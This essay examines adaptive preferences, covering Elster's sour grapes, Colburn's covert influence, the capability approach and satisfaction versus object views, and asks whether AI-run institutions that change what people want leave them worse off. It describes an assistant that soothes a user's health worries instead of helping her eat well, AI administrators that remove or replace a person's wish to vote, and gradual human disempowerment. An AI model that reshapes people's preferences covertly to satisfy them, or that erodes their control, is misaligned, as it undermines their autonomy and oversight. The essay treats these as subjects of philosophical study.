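# Whose preferences count when AI changes what people want: adaptive preferences and human self-direction

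## What is the question?

An adaptive preference is one that someone forms or changes because of what is available to them. A person who cannot afford to travel may come to like staying at home, and a person who grew up without books may never want any. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how much such preferences should count in judging whether a life or a policy has gone well. The argument now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI systems may come to run many of the institutions where people learn what to want.

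Suppose one group of people, the founders, live at a time when humans still run their own governments, companies and schools. They value human self-direction, meaning they want people rather than AI-run institutions to decide the course of their societies. Over several generations, the institutions nevertheless pass to AI systems, which do the work better and more cheaply. A second group, the heirs, grow up under these AI-run institutions. They are healthy and prosperous, and nobody mistreats them. They do not mind that AI systems make the large decisions, and some find the old system of elections and committees slightly absurd.

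If self-government is good in itself, the heirs have lost something, even if they don't think so. The case is harder to judge if things are good only because people want them, because the founders wanted one future and the heirs want another, and the heirs' wants come from the change that the founders opposed.

### The preference view

On the preference view, outcomes are good or bad only because of what people want. Philosophers call this view preferentialism, and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, states it as the claim that intrinsic preferences determine intrinsic value. An intrinsic preference is a desire for something for its own sake. The restriction to intrinsic preferences matters because founders who want human self-direction only because they expect AI systems to govern badly have no complaint left if the systems govern well. Their conflict with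 the heirs remains only if they want people to be in charge even where the AI systems would do the job better.

Much of the literature concerns a narrower theory about what is good *for* a person, the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being. On this theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants and worse when she does not. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, surveys the arguments for it, most of which also apply to the preference view.

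Its main attraction is that it imposes no ideal on anyone. Heathwood quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who called this "preference autonomy" and held that the final test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. It is hard to believe that we can benefit a woman by giving her things she does not care about and never will. Rival theories list goods such as knowledge or friendship and count them as good for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that these theories face a persistent charge of élitism, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Telling contented heirs that they live badly because they do not govern themselves invites the same charge. Economists had a more practical reason for adopting the theory. Pleasure is hard to measure, but choices can be observed and seem to reveal what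 people prefer.

William James gave the moral version of this thought, which the essay collection *Preferences* reprints as an epigraph. He held that any demand any creature makes, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake unless it conflicts with another creature's demand. The founders' and heirs' demands do conflict, and the principle that supports each of them does not determine which should yield.

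An old objection to preference theories is that people usually want things because they think them good, rather than the other way around; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the point to Aristotle. The founders would very likely say that they want self-direction because it matters, and they would be puzzled to hear that it matters because they want it. A preference theorist has to reply that the founders are right to count its loss as bad but mistaken about where its value comes from. This is a real weakness of the view. The alternative is to tell people what is good for them against their own settled judgement, which many philosophers find worse.

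The preference view also counts wants about things the person never experiences. On the standard account, a desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, even if the person feels nothing and never finds out. A well-known argument for this is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give someone whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life while she believed they were real. A user who wanted to write a great novel would have only the experience of writing one, and most people would say she had not got what she wanted. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the more everyday example of a father who wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know that they are. In another example, someone wants the rhino to survive and the last rhinos die today, which is bad even if he never finds out.

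The founders' want is of this type, since it reaches past their own deaths. Some theorists would exclude it. They start from a case in which Derek Parfit meets a stranger with what seems a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never learns that the stranger later did. It is implausible that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. Mark Overvold responds by counting only wants for states of affairs that require the person to exist at the time. Heathwood has suggested counting only wants whose fulfilment the person becomes aware of. Either restriction would exclude the founders' want about how societies run after their deaths, leaving only the heirs' wants to count.

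But Parfit's case counts much more strongly against the claim that the recovery made Parfit better off than against the claim that it made the *outcome* better. The preference view needs only the second claim, so a preference theorist can say that an AI-directed future is worse because the founders wanted something else, without saying that the dead founders are worse off.

### Three ways to end a conflict between a want and the world

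Suppose a founder lives to see her city pass to AI administrators who hold no elections, and she wants a vote. The administrators can give her one. They can also bring her to stop caring about votes, or to want something she already has, such as clean streets and no political quarrels, more than she ever wanted a vote. In all three cases, she ends up with no unmet want about how her city is run.

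A founder whose want is removed no longer cares about the matter, while a founder whose want is replaced has a new one that the city already satisfies. Preference theorists disagree about whether the new, satisfied want adds anything good, because some place the good in the satisfying of wants (the satisfaction version of the view) and others in the things wanted (the object version).

Losing a desire is not always suspect. People outgrow ambitions and are glad of it, and Heathwood mentions the Buddhist teaching that the way to well-being is to extinguish desire altogether. But a person who cannot get what he really wants, and adapts until he wants only what he has, seems unfortunate, and Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to account for this. The best-known form of such adaptation is sour grapes, in which a person stops wanting something because he cannot have it, without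 noticing that this is the reason.

The same gap appears in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. A score based only on satisfaction would not count this as a failure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that judging a system only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects their agency or shapes what they come to want.

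### Whose preferences?

To judge between the founders' future and the heirs', the preference view needs a rule about whose preferences count. One rule is to go by the founders, who formed their preference before AI systems ran anything, so nobody can suspect those systems of having produced it. Rønnow-Rasmussen calls a preference like theirs, held earlier about how things should be now, a past-for-now preference. A second rule is to go by whoever is alive at the time, so that each group's preferences govern its own period. This fits the common view that people should not have to live by their great-grandparents' tastes. A third rule is to go by the last people to judge, who look back and approve or regret the whole course of events, since only they know how it turned out.

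These rules can conflict even within one life. Heathwood imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. He should jump if his earlier preference counts, but not if his preference on the day does. If he stays on the ground and then regrets it for years, his last preference matches his first. In Alice's case, the first and last preferences conflict, because the early Alice is horrified by what the assistant has done and the final Alice endorses it.

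Suppose we go by the last people to judge, and the last heirs think the founders wasted their time governing themselves. Their opinion then counts against the founders' period, even though everyone alive during it was glad to be governing. If we instead go by whoever is alive at the time, the heirs' opinion doesn't count against that period.

A fourth answer is to count idealised preferences instead of actual ones, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. The usual reason is that actual preferences can rest on mistakes of fact. Someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries, would presumably stop wanting it if he knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example closer to the case of the heirs, a young man who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He is now free to leave and work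 as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. Perhaps he would have been better off outside. Heirs who have never seen a human-run society are in much the same position.

The founders are uninformed too, because they have never lived under competent AI direction, and their preference against it may rest on that ignorance. A fair idealisation would have to inform both groups, and they might still disagree. Information does not remove every want that others find strange. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count blades of grass. It is also unclear whether people benefit from receiving what their better-informed selves would have chosen. James Griffin remarked that he would not benefit from being given caviar now, because he had not acquired the taste. Similarly, heirs who do not want self-government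 might not benefit from being given it on the ground that they would want it if informed.

These rules can also be combined. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. Someone must still choose the weights. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this proposal for AI.

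The table below uses invented numbers to make the conflict precise. Each number shows how strongly a group favours a future, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Human-directed future | AI-directed future |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 8 | 2 |
| Heirs raised under human direction | 7 | 3 |
| Heirs raised under AI direction | 3 | 8 |

The table has two rows for the heirs because their wants depend on the institutions they grow up under. Only one of these rows will ever describe real people, and which one depends on the course society takes. Each set of heirs prefers the arrangement it grew up under. In the table, the groups are the same size, an 8 means the same strength of preference for a founder as for an heir, and the two futures are equally comfortable. These are generous assumptions, and comparing strengths of preference between people is a separate problem. Even with these simplifications,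 different rules for whose preferences count lead to different conclusions about which future is better.

### Gradual disempowerment

The example matters in practice because some people expect something like it to happen. They call it gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over people's work in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by their labour. Competition then pushes out those who keep relying on human workers, and companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence policy and public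 opinion in its favour. Because people also lose influence over culture, the same process may change how much they want to have influence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to restore it. People could be disempowered in this sense and still survive and prosper materially. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment under this definition, since people may keep the power to revise the arrangement. The heirs are hard to classify because they might keep every legal power to take back control and never want to use it.

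In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) calls humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation "disenfranchisement", and mostly leaves open whether it is bad. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, personally estimated the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent in an interview with Wilbin (2025), meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. Whether the heirs' world counts as doom depends on whether "what humanity values" refers to the founders' values or the heirs'.

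*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) objects that almost all individuals have always been close to powerless, so a world managed by AI might feel much the same to most of them. That is a fair point about daily life, but the founders' preference is about who directs their societies, not how much say each of them has personally. The essay also grants that the change would be very bad for humanity as a whole.

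*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a more damaging criticism, that a gradual scenario has AI systems orchestrate society without people ever challenging them. People often do resist when they lose power, so a forecast that leaves this out is incomplete. Contented heirs are one possible explanation for the missing resistance, because people who no longer want a say have no reason to fight for one.

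## What are adaptive preferences, and what is wrong with them?

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and walks away saying that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), he asks why a society should base its choices on what people want if people tend to want only what they can get. He is criticizing utilitarianism, the theory that the best choice is the one that produces the most welfare. Utilitarians often measure welfare by how well people's wants are satisfied. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

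Elster repeated the argument almost word for word in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The argument is a problem for any theory that takes people's wants as given, including the preference view. Someone who defends AI-run institutions by saying that the heirs are content is relying on contentment that the institutions helped to produce.

### How sour grapes differs from other changes of mind

Wanting many things that one cannot have is painful. According to Elster, sour grapes is one way the mind ends that pain. It works without the person's awareness, more like a drive than a decision. Several other processes can produce the same preferences, and Elster thinks most of them are harmless.

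A farm labourer who dislikes the idea of city life might move to the city anyway and come to prefer it. He may have learned what the city is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. To tell which, Elster imagines sending him back. If he learned something, he should still prefer the city once he is home, but if he prefers the country again as soon as he returns, his preference was only following his situation. Elster admits that the test is rough, because an addiction can also survive a change of situation. But he thinks a preference based on learning should count for more than the one it replaced, since the person who holds it knows both ways of life.

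Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning, which he finds in the Stoics and the Buddhists. A man in a less than perfect marriage may find himself dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down, which is sour grapes, or he may set out to appreciate the woman who accepted him, which is character planning. The planner sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a desire about his own desires. Sour grapes also tends to lower people's hopes further than their situation requires, whereas a planner can in principle stop at the right point.

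Some couples marry partly so that neither can leave on a whim. Like people with adaptive preferences, they end up wanting only what is open to them, but they closed off the alternatives because of what they already wanted. Elster calls this precommitment. He warns that the restriction can later start to shape the preference, so that the couple stay together only because leaving has become hard. A generation that hands government to AI systems because it prefers their rule has precommitted in this sense. If it later finds the idea of taking government back absurd, it may be unable to tell whether it still holds its original preference or has adapted to the handover.

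Other people may also shape someone's wants on purpose, as when rulers control information to keep their subjects content with little. Elster condemns such manipulation outright, but he doubts that it explains much of the submission in history. He argues that subjects who cannot change their situation adapt to relieve a constant frustration they find unbearable, and their rulers benefit without having planned it. By the same reasoning, the heirs could become content without any AI system manipulating them.

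Elster also distinguishes sour grapes from wishful thinking. An employee who misses a promotion and says that his superiors fear his ability is engaged in wishful thinking, because he has misread the situation. If he instead decides that the job was never worth having, he has changed his evaluation of it, which is sour grapes. The fable blurs this distinction, because a fox who thinks ripe grapes are sour has a false belief about them. The philosopher Hugh Breakey (2010) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that the fox could sensibly have stopped wanting grapes he could not reach, but was irrational to believe without evidence that they tasted bad.

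### Satisfaction and autonomy

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose it raised people's wants faster than it raised their ability to satisfy them. The invented numbers below fit his assumptions and show the total satisfaction each society would give people with each set of wants.

| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | Richer industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
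| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Before the change, people live in the society that suits them best, and their satisfaction is 10. Afterwards it is 7, but they want still more industry and would hate to go back. A utilitarian who can only rank societies cannot recommend either one, because people prefer the old society before the change and the new one after it. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction has to prefer the old society, where satisfaction was higher.

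Elster finds this unacceptable. In his view, people who had wanted little because little was available came to have wants that were more truly their own, and this gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. Otherwise, a government could rightly solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He concludes that ethics needs history, because we cannot always tell from people's present wants how they came to have them. He concedes that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead rather than from higher wants, and that a utilitarian could dismiss that part as irrational.

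The change from founders to heirs goes in the opposite direction, from a demanding want to one that is easily met. If Elster is right, the heirs' society could be worse even if they are more satisfied than the founders ever were. But his argument is hard to reconcile with the preference view, because it treats autonomy as worth having even when it leaves people less satisfied. A strict preference theorist will ask why autonomy should matter to people who don't want it.

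### Covert influence

Elster never defined autonomy. In the book, he treated desires as autonomous if they remained after setting aside those that come from suspect mechanisms such as sour grapes. Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need some idea of autonomy before we can say why sour grapes undermines it.

Colburn also thinks that Elster can't clearly distinguish sour grapes from character planning. Elster calls sour grapes "causal", but character planning has causes too. Being unconscious can't be what makes sour grapes a problem, because hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. The fact that a character planner acts on a desire about her desires isn't enough to separate the two either. In a case Colburn borrows from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife strongly wants not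 to wash the dishes and also wants to be the obedient sort of wife who has no such wants. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent women.

Colburn defines a person as autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. She is not deciding for herself if what explains her commitment must stay hidden from her to explain it, which Colburn calls covert influence. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may experience the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference that they sincerely hold.

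The fox, likewise, cannot go on thinking that the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A character planner knows what she is doing and can keep doing it. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two differently and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. A fox's preferences are incoherent if he scorns one bunch of grapes but still longs for every other bunch like it.

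Colburn's proposal explains more than Elster's, and it does not make failing to reflect a fault in itself. He offers it as one requirement of independent judgement and leaves open whether there are others. Donald Bruckner replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences that arise covertly. This is a fair challenge from anyone who cares only about whether people get what they want, since ice cream bought because of a hidden prompt may taste as good as any other. Colburn accepts that his argument will not persuade people who think autonomy is unimportant.

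### Deprived people who want little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to question satisfaction as a measure of welfare. Their capability approach instead judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns, quotes Sen's remark that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still score high on happiness if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". A government that measured welfare by satisfaction would then overlook some of the people who most need its help.

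Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) discusses Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women have to put up with. In another of Nussbaum's cases, a consciousness-raising programme made a group of women much more discontented, and they began to press the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. As in Elster's account of the Industrial Revolution, their satisfaction fell, and Nussbaum counts the change as progress.

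Sen and Nussbaum can both call a preference adaptive without showing that the person gave up an earlier one. So can the philosopher Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes. For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that do not favour her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better conditions. All three criteria depend on a standard of flourishing that does not come from what people want.

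Critics call this paternalism. Nussbaum admits that she is going against many women's preferences about their lives. She replies that the political goal is to give people capabilities, not to make them use them, so a woman must be able to study or take a job but may decline to do either. Nussbaum says this only partly avoids the problem, because the kind of choice she has in mind involves more critical reasoning than many people do.

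In practice, outsiders may also see adaptation where there is none. Drawing on Khader, Robeyns warns that they may blame a person's psychology for what is really a lack of options, miss a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. The evidence on how common adaptive preferences are is mixed. Tania Burchardt found that the aspirations of people born in Britain in 1970 varied with their social background. Even among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. David Clark, who works on development, found only limited support for the adaptation argument in his field.

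Breakey doubts that Vasanti's preferences had adapted at all. She still hated the abuse, but had come to believe that nothing could be done about it, or that her own wishes did not matter. He calls this resignation. A preference theorist can therefore still count her wish for the abuse to end, and can say that her life is going badly without relying on a list of objective goods. This reply is harder to apply to the heirs, because they have no unspoken wish for self-government to count.

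### The defence of adaptation

Some adaptation is sensible. Most children who wish they could fly eventually stop wishing it, and Nussbaum agrees that they are better off for it. Breakey follows the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to want what one is unlikely to get. Such wants bring disappointment and anxiety, and they give anyone who can grant or refuse them power over us. He argues that a person who gives up such wants may be taking charge of her life, even if she does it half-consciously, by burning old photographs or telling herself to grow up.

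Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences is more general. As Breakey reports it, Bruckner thinks the origin of a preference matters less than whether the person would endorse it after examining it. If she would, the preference is rational and gives her a real reason to act. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and forbidding her to play would harm her, even though she came to love it through mistreatment. Much of what anyone wants would fail a stricter test. Most people did not choose the food or the language they grew up with, but it is not irrational for them to prefer these.

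It is hard to say what counts as examining a preference. Friedman's obedient wife might well endorse her obedience if she examines it using the values she was raised with. Requiring her to know everything about the alternatives would be too strict, since hardly anybody's preferences would pass. Bruckner's test is most convincing when people have some experience of the life they are turning down.

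The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation does not in itself make a preference defective. If we should distrust a preference that adapted to narrow options, it must be because of some other fault, which would equally discredit a preference that had never adapted. Two women might both want to spend their lives in the village where they were born, though only one could ever afford to leave. If they know equally well what the city offers and care equally about staying, it would be strange to respect only the richer woman's wish. A follower of Elster can answer that poverty might have produced the poorer woman's wish but cannot have produced the other's. That is a reason to look more closely at her wish, but it does not show that anything is wrong with it.

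Examining whether preferences are adaptive can turn into a refusal to listen to the people who hold them. Many disabled people are content with their lives and do not wish to lose their disabilities, but others sometimes explain this away as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes warns against this use of the idea in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and later work. Explaining the contentment away presupposes that disability is bad for people, which disabled people's testimony calls into question. In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes defends a "mere-difference" view, on which a disability makes a person's life different but does not by itself make it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* makes the related point that definitions of disability should not include harm, because that would settle in advance whether disability is harmful.

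A founder can easily make the mistake that Barnes describes. She might say that the heirs' contentment should not count because it is adaptive, and that it must be adaptive because nobody could be content without self-government unless something had distorted their wants. She has then already assumed that self-government is good for people whether they want it or not, so calling their contentment adaptive adds nothing to her argument.

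Jessica Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, suggests a way to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without insulting anyone. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for a person or to what a just society would provide for her, and Begon thinks only the first problem involves irrationality. A wheelchair user who has come to enjoy staying at home in a town without ramps may be reasonable, but her contentment doesn't excuse the town from building them.

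### Do the accounts reach the heirs?

Elster explains sour grapes as a way of relieving the frustration of wanting something one cannot have, as the fox wanted the grapes. This fits founders who lose the vote and then decide that elections were always a farce. The heirs never wanted the vote, so they had no frustration to relieve. Resignation, in Breakey's sense, also applies only to people who still want something but no longer expect to get it.

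Elster offers a test that does not depend on what a person wanted earlier. If she wants something, is free to have it, and knows she is free not to have it, then a lack of alternatives cannot have made her want it. Heirs who know they could take government back would pass, provided they really could. If they no longer know how to run a country, or have never heard that people once did, their contentment remains suspect. Elster would be less suspicious if they wanted plenty of other things they could not have, since this would suggest that their wants do not simply adjust to their circumstances.

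The founders pass the test more easily, because both options were still open to them. This gives a preference theorist some reason, though not a strong one, to trust the founders' preference over the heirs' without first claiming that self-government is good. As Elster says, a want that passes the test may still have some other disreputable cause, and the founders may have been moved by pride or fear of the unfamiliar.

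Covert influence can affect any generation, but it does not affect every contented heir. An heir might say that she likes AI direction because she grew up with it, and go on liking it. Colburn would not object to her preference as covertly influenced, because her upbringing is no secret and the preference survives her knowing about it. He would object if AI systems had quietly steered what she read and whom she admired, by methods that would stop working once she noticed them. His account therefore separates heirs whose institutions merely made a way of life familiar from heirs whose institutions secretly influenced them, even though both groups might describe their contentment in the same words.

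The capability approach applies to both founders and heirs because what matters is what people can do, not what they used to want. By Khader's definition, the heirs' preference is adaptive if a life without self-direction is inconsistent with basic flourishing. But the heirs are healthy and prosperous, and Khader deliberately limits her standard to basics that cultures are more likely to agree on, so their preference may not qualify. Nussbaum's list of capabilities is more demanding and includes being able to take part in political choices. Relying on that list means abandoning the preference view, because self-government then matters whether or not anyone wants it. Even Nussbaum's standard might not satisfy the founders, since a right to self-government that nobody ever exercised could meet it.

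Bruckner's test also applies to both generations and mostly favours the heirs. Contented heirs would presumably endorse their contentment on reflection, and heirs raised under human direction would endorse the opposite preference just as sincerely. Since both preferences can pass the test as rational, it gives no reason to prefer one future over the other.

Breakey thinks a fully rational adaptive preference gives a person good grounds for accepting or refusing what happens to her, but poor grounds for deciding what opportunities others get, since they may be in a different position. On this view, the heirs could reasonably live under AI direction themselves, but their contentment would not entitle them to deny their children the option of self-government.

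## Can a preference be satisfied by changing it?

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin at first defined liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He later revised this definition because it implied that a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave. "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free," he wrote, and he thought this absurd. In his revised view, a person's freedom depends on how many options are open to him, including those he doesn't want to take.

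The philosopher Philip Pettit often uses this correction. In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) finds the view that Berlin abandoned in Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's critic John Bramhall had asked him whether a man is free to play tennis if somebody has shut the door of the court without his knowledge. Hobbes answered that the shut door is no obstacle until the man wants to play.

Pettit restates the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Suppose someone can choose A or B, and an official may interfere with either choice. For Hobbes, the threat to her freedom is

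P(A) × P(interference if A) + P(B) × P(interference if B).

If an official would block option A nine times in ten and option B one time in ten, a woman who is equally likely to choose either has a 0.5 chance of being blocked. If she trains herself never to want A, that chance falls to 0.1, although the official is as ready to interfere as before. Berlin would require the chance of interference to be low for both options, whichever she is likely to choose.

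Pettit thinks Berlin should have required more for freedom than open doors. If open doors were enough, a person at the mercy of a hostile doorkeeper could free herself by flattery. He concludes that she is free only if interference would be unlikely even if the doorkeeper turned hostile. Heirs are not free in this sense if they can rely only on their AI administrators' goodwill to return power on request.

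These arguments are about freedom, though, so a preference theorist can accept them without changing her theory. She can agree that the contented prisoner is not free and still question whether he is worse off. To challenge her theory, a critic needs cases in which changing what people want fails to do them good.

### Changing the world or changing the want

Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it is sometimes right to satisfy people by changing their wants to fit the facts. In her example, a teenager named Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't improve. Her parents are right to encourage an interest in painting or sport. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip. If a friend persuades one of them to prefer the other's choice,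 both can get what they want.

But if satisfaction is all that counts, there is no reason to stop there. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied wants and gives her the strongest possible want for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she will want it to be even. Connecting everybody to the machine would give the existing population as much satisfaction as it could have. A preference utilitarian, who holds that we ought to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, would therefore have to connect everybody. Zinke finds this hard to accept, but adds that it isn't a problem for readers who don't mind it.

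Most people do not want anyone to tamper with their wants, but Zinke replies that the machine can change those protective wants first. AI administrators who wanted a founder to stop caring about votes could begin by making her indifferent to whether she cares. She would then have no objection when they removed the want itself. One exception may be a wish that nobody interfere with any of her wishes, including this one. Removing that wish would violate it, but this would be a single violation weighed against everything the machine provides.

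### A drug and a painted tree

Derek Parfit described a less extreme case in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

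Most people would refuse the offer and would regret the addiction if Parfit went ahead. But on a theory that adds up all of a person's desires, he would probably have made them better off. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 8 and the wish not to be an addict a strength of 3, and count satisfied desires as gains and frustrated ones as losses. Over ten thousand days, the addict gains 80,000 from the injections and loses 30,000 from being an addict against her will, for a net gain of 50,000. Without the drug, she would have gained only 30,000, from her satisfied wish not to be an addict.

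Parfit thought it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Someone comparing life with and without the addiction would choose life without it. Her ten thousand morning desires are not global preferences, so they do not count against that choice.

This gives the right answer about the drug, but only because the drug doesn't change her view of her life. A more thorough drug would also make her glad to be an addict, and her global preference would then favour the addiction. Likewise, a founder whose administrators have changed her mind may look back over her whole life and sincerely prefer the part in which she no longer cared who governed.

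Christoph Fehige gives an example that involves neither regret nor addiction. We paint a tree red and give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. She had no feelings about the tree before, and now she has one more satisfied want. It is hard to believe that we have done her any good, but if satisfied wants are good in themselves, we have, and we could do her more good by repeating the procedure with other trees.

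Kate's case is a stronger objection than Parfit's to the idea that satisfaction adds value. A defender of adding up desires can say that Parfit's addict is more averse to the drug than he looks, or that we cannot help imagining his cravings as unpleasant. Neither explanation works for Kate, because the pill has no downside for her. The defender could reply that Kate benefits too slightly for us to notice. But that reply becomes less believable the stronger we make her desire, since a woman with an overwhelming desire for a red tree seems odder than Kate but no better off.

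### Is the good in the satisfying or in the thing wanted?

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg (1996) distinguished the satisfaction and object versions of the preference view, and the two versions lead to different answers here. On the object version, as Rønnow-Rasmussen explains it, a person's wanting something is the source of its value, but the thing has that value because of its own features.

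The object version is closer to how wanting feels. A founder who wants elections is thinking about elections, and it would be strange for her to care instead about the world containing a satisfied want for elections. If she did, a satisfied want for something else would be just as good.

Suppose the founder whose city has passed to AI administrators has a want of strength 8 for a vote, and the administrators could replace it with a want of strength 9 for clean streets. The streets will be clean whatever they do. The table shows the value of each of the administrators' options. On the first two views, only the wants she has afterwards count. The middle column shows Fehige's view, on which frustrated wants are bad but satisfied ones add nothing.

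| What the administrators do | Satisfaction version | Fehige's view | Object version, judged by her original want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the vote | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Leave her wanting it | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Remove the want | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with a want for clean streets | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On the satisfaction version, the best thing the administrators can do is replace her want, which is slightly better than giving her what she asked for. The new want could be for any fact, not just clean streets, as long as they could make her want it strongly enough. Replacing a frustrated want with an easy one then counts as an improvement, and the easier the new want is to satisfy, the more reliable the improvement.

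On the object version, neither removing the want nor replacing it brings the vote any closer, so neither achieves anything. The founders would hope for this answer, but it depends on judging by the founder's original want. If we judge by the want she ends up with, clean streets are what is good, the city has them in every case, and the missing vote is no loss. The object version therefore protects the founder only if we add a rule that her earlier want, not her later one, determines what is good.

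Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks supporters of the object version have to show that a thing's value does not come and go as people's preferences change, because they want that value to belong to the thing itself. He does not see how they can. They also have to explain how to add up votes, clean streets and red trees, which have no common unit, whereas the satisfaction version measures everything in satisfied preferences.

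In *Changing preferences*, a thesis on how preference theories handle changes of preference, Krister Bykvist calls a theory outcome-transcendent if it allows an outcome to be judged by preferences that nobody has in that outcome. Such a theory could fault the founder's contentment because she would still have wanted a vote if the administrators had left her alone. Bykvist argues that outcome-transcendent theories have implausible implications when preferences change, and that they do not fit consequentialism, the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends on the value of its outcome. Because these theories go together with the object version, he concludes that a preference utilitarian has good reason to accept the satisfaction version. If he is right, most defenders of the view ought to hold the satisfaction version, which offers the founders no protection.

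### Satisfied wants that add nothing

Fehige (1998) concludes from Kate's case that creating a satisfied want is pointless. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, he writes that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal, while a frustrated preference is bad. He agrees with the utilitarian that we should give people what they want, but he thinks the reason is to prevent frustration.

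Fehige holds this view as a proponent of preference theories. He and Ulla Wessels declare in the preface to their edited collection, *Preferences*, that morality is essentially about welfare and welfare about preferences. His chapter belongs to a symposium in that collection on actions that determine which preferences will exist, such as having a child. A society also acts in this way when it chooses the institutions its children will grow up under.

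Antifrustrationism avoids many of the apparent problems with the satisfaction version. Painting the tree does Kate no good, and supplying the addict with the drug cannot make up for her unmet wish to be free of it. The administrators could no longer argue that satisfying the founder's new want for clean streets was better than giving her the vote, because satisfying that new want is worth nothing. If she still minds what they did to her, no number of new satisfactions can compensate for it.

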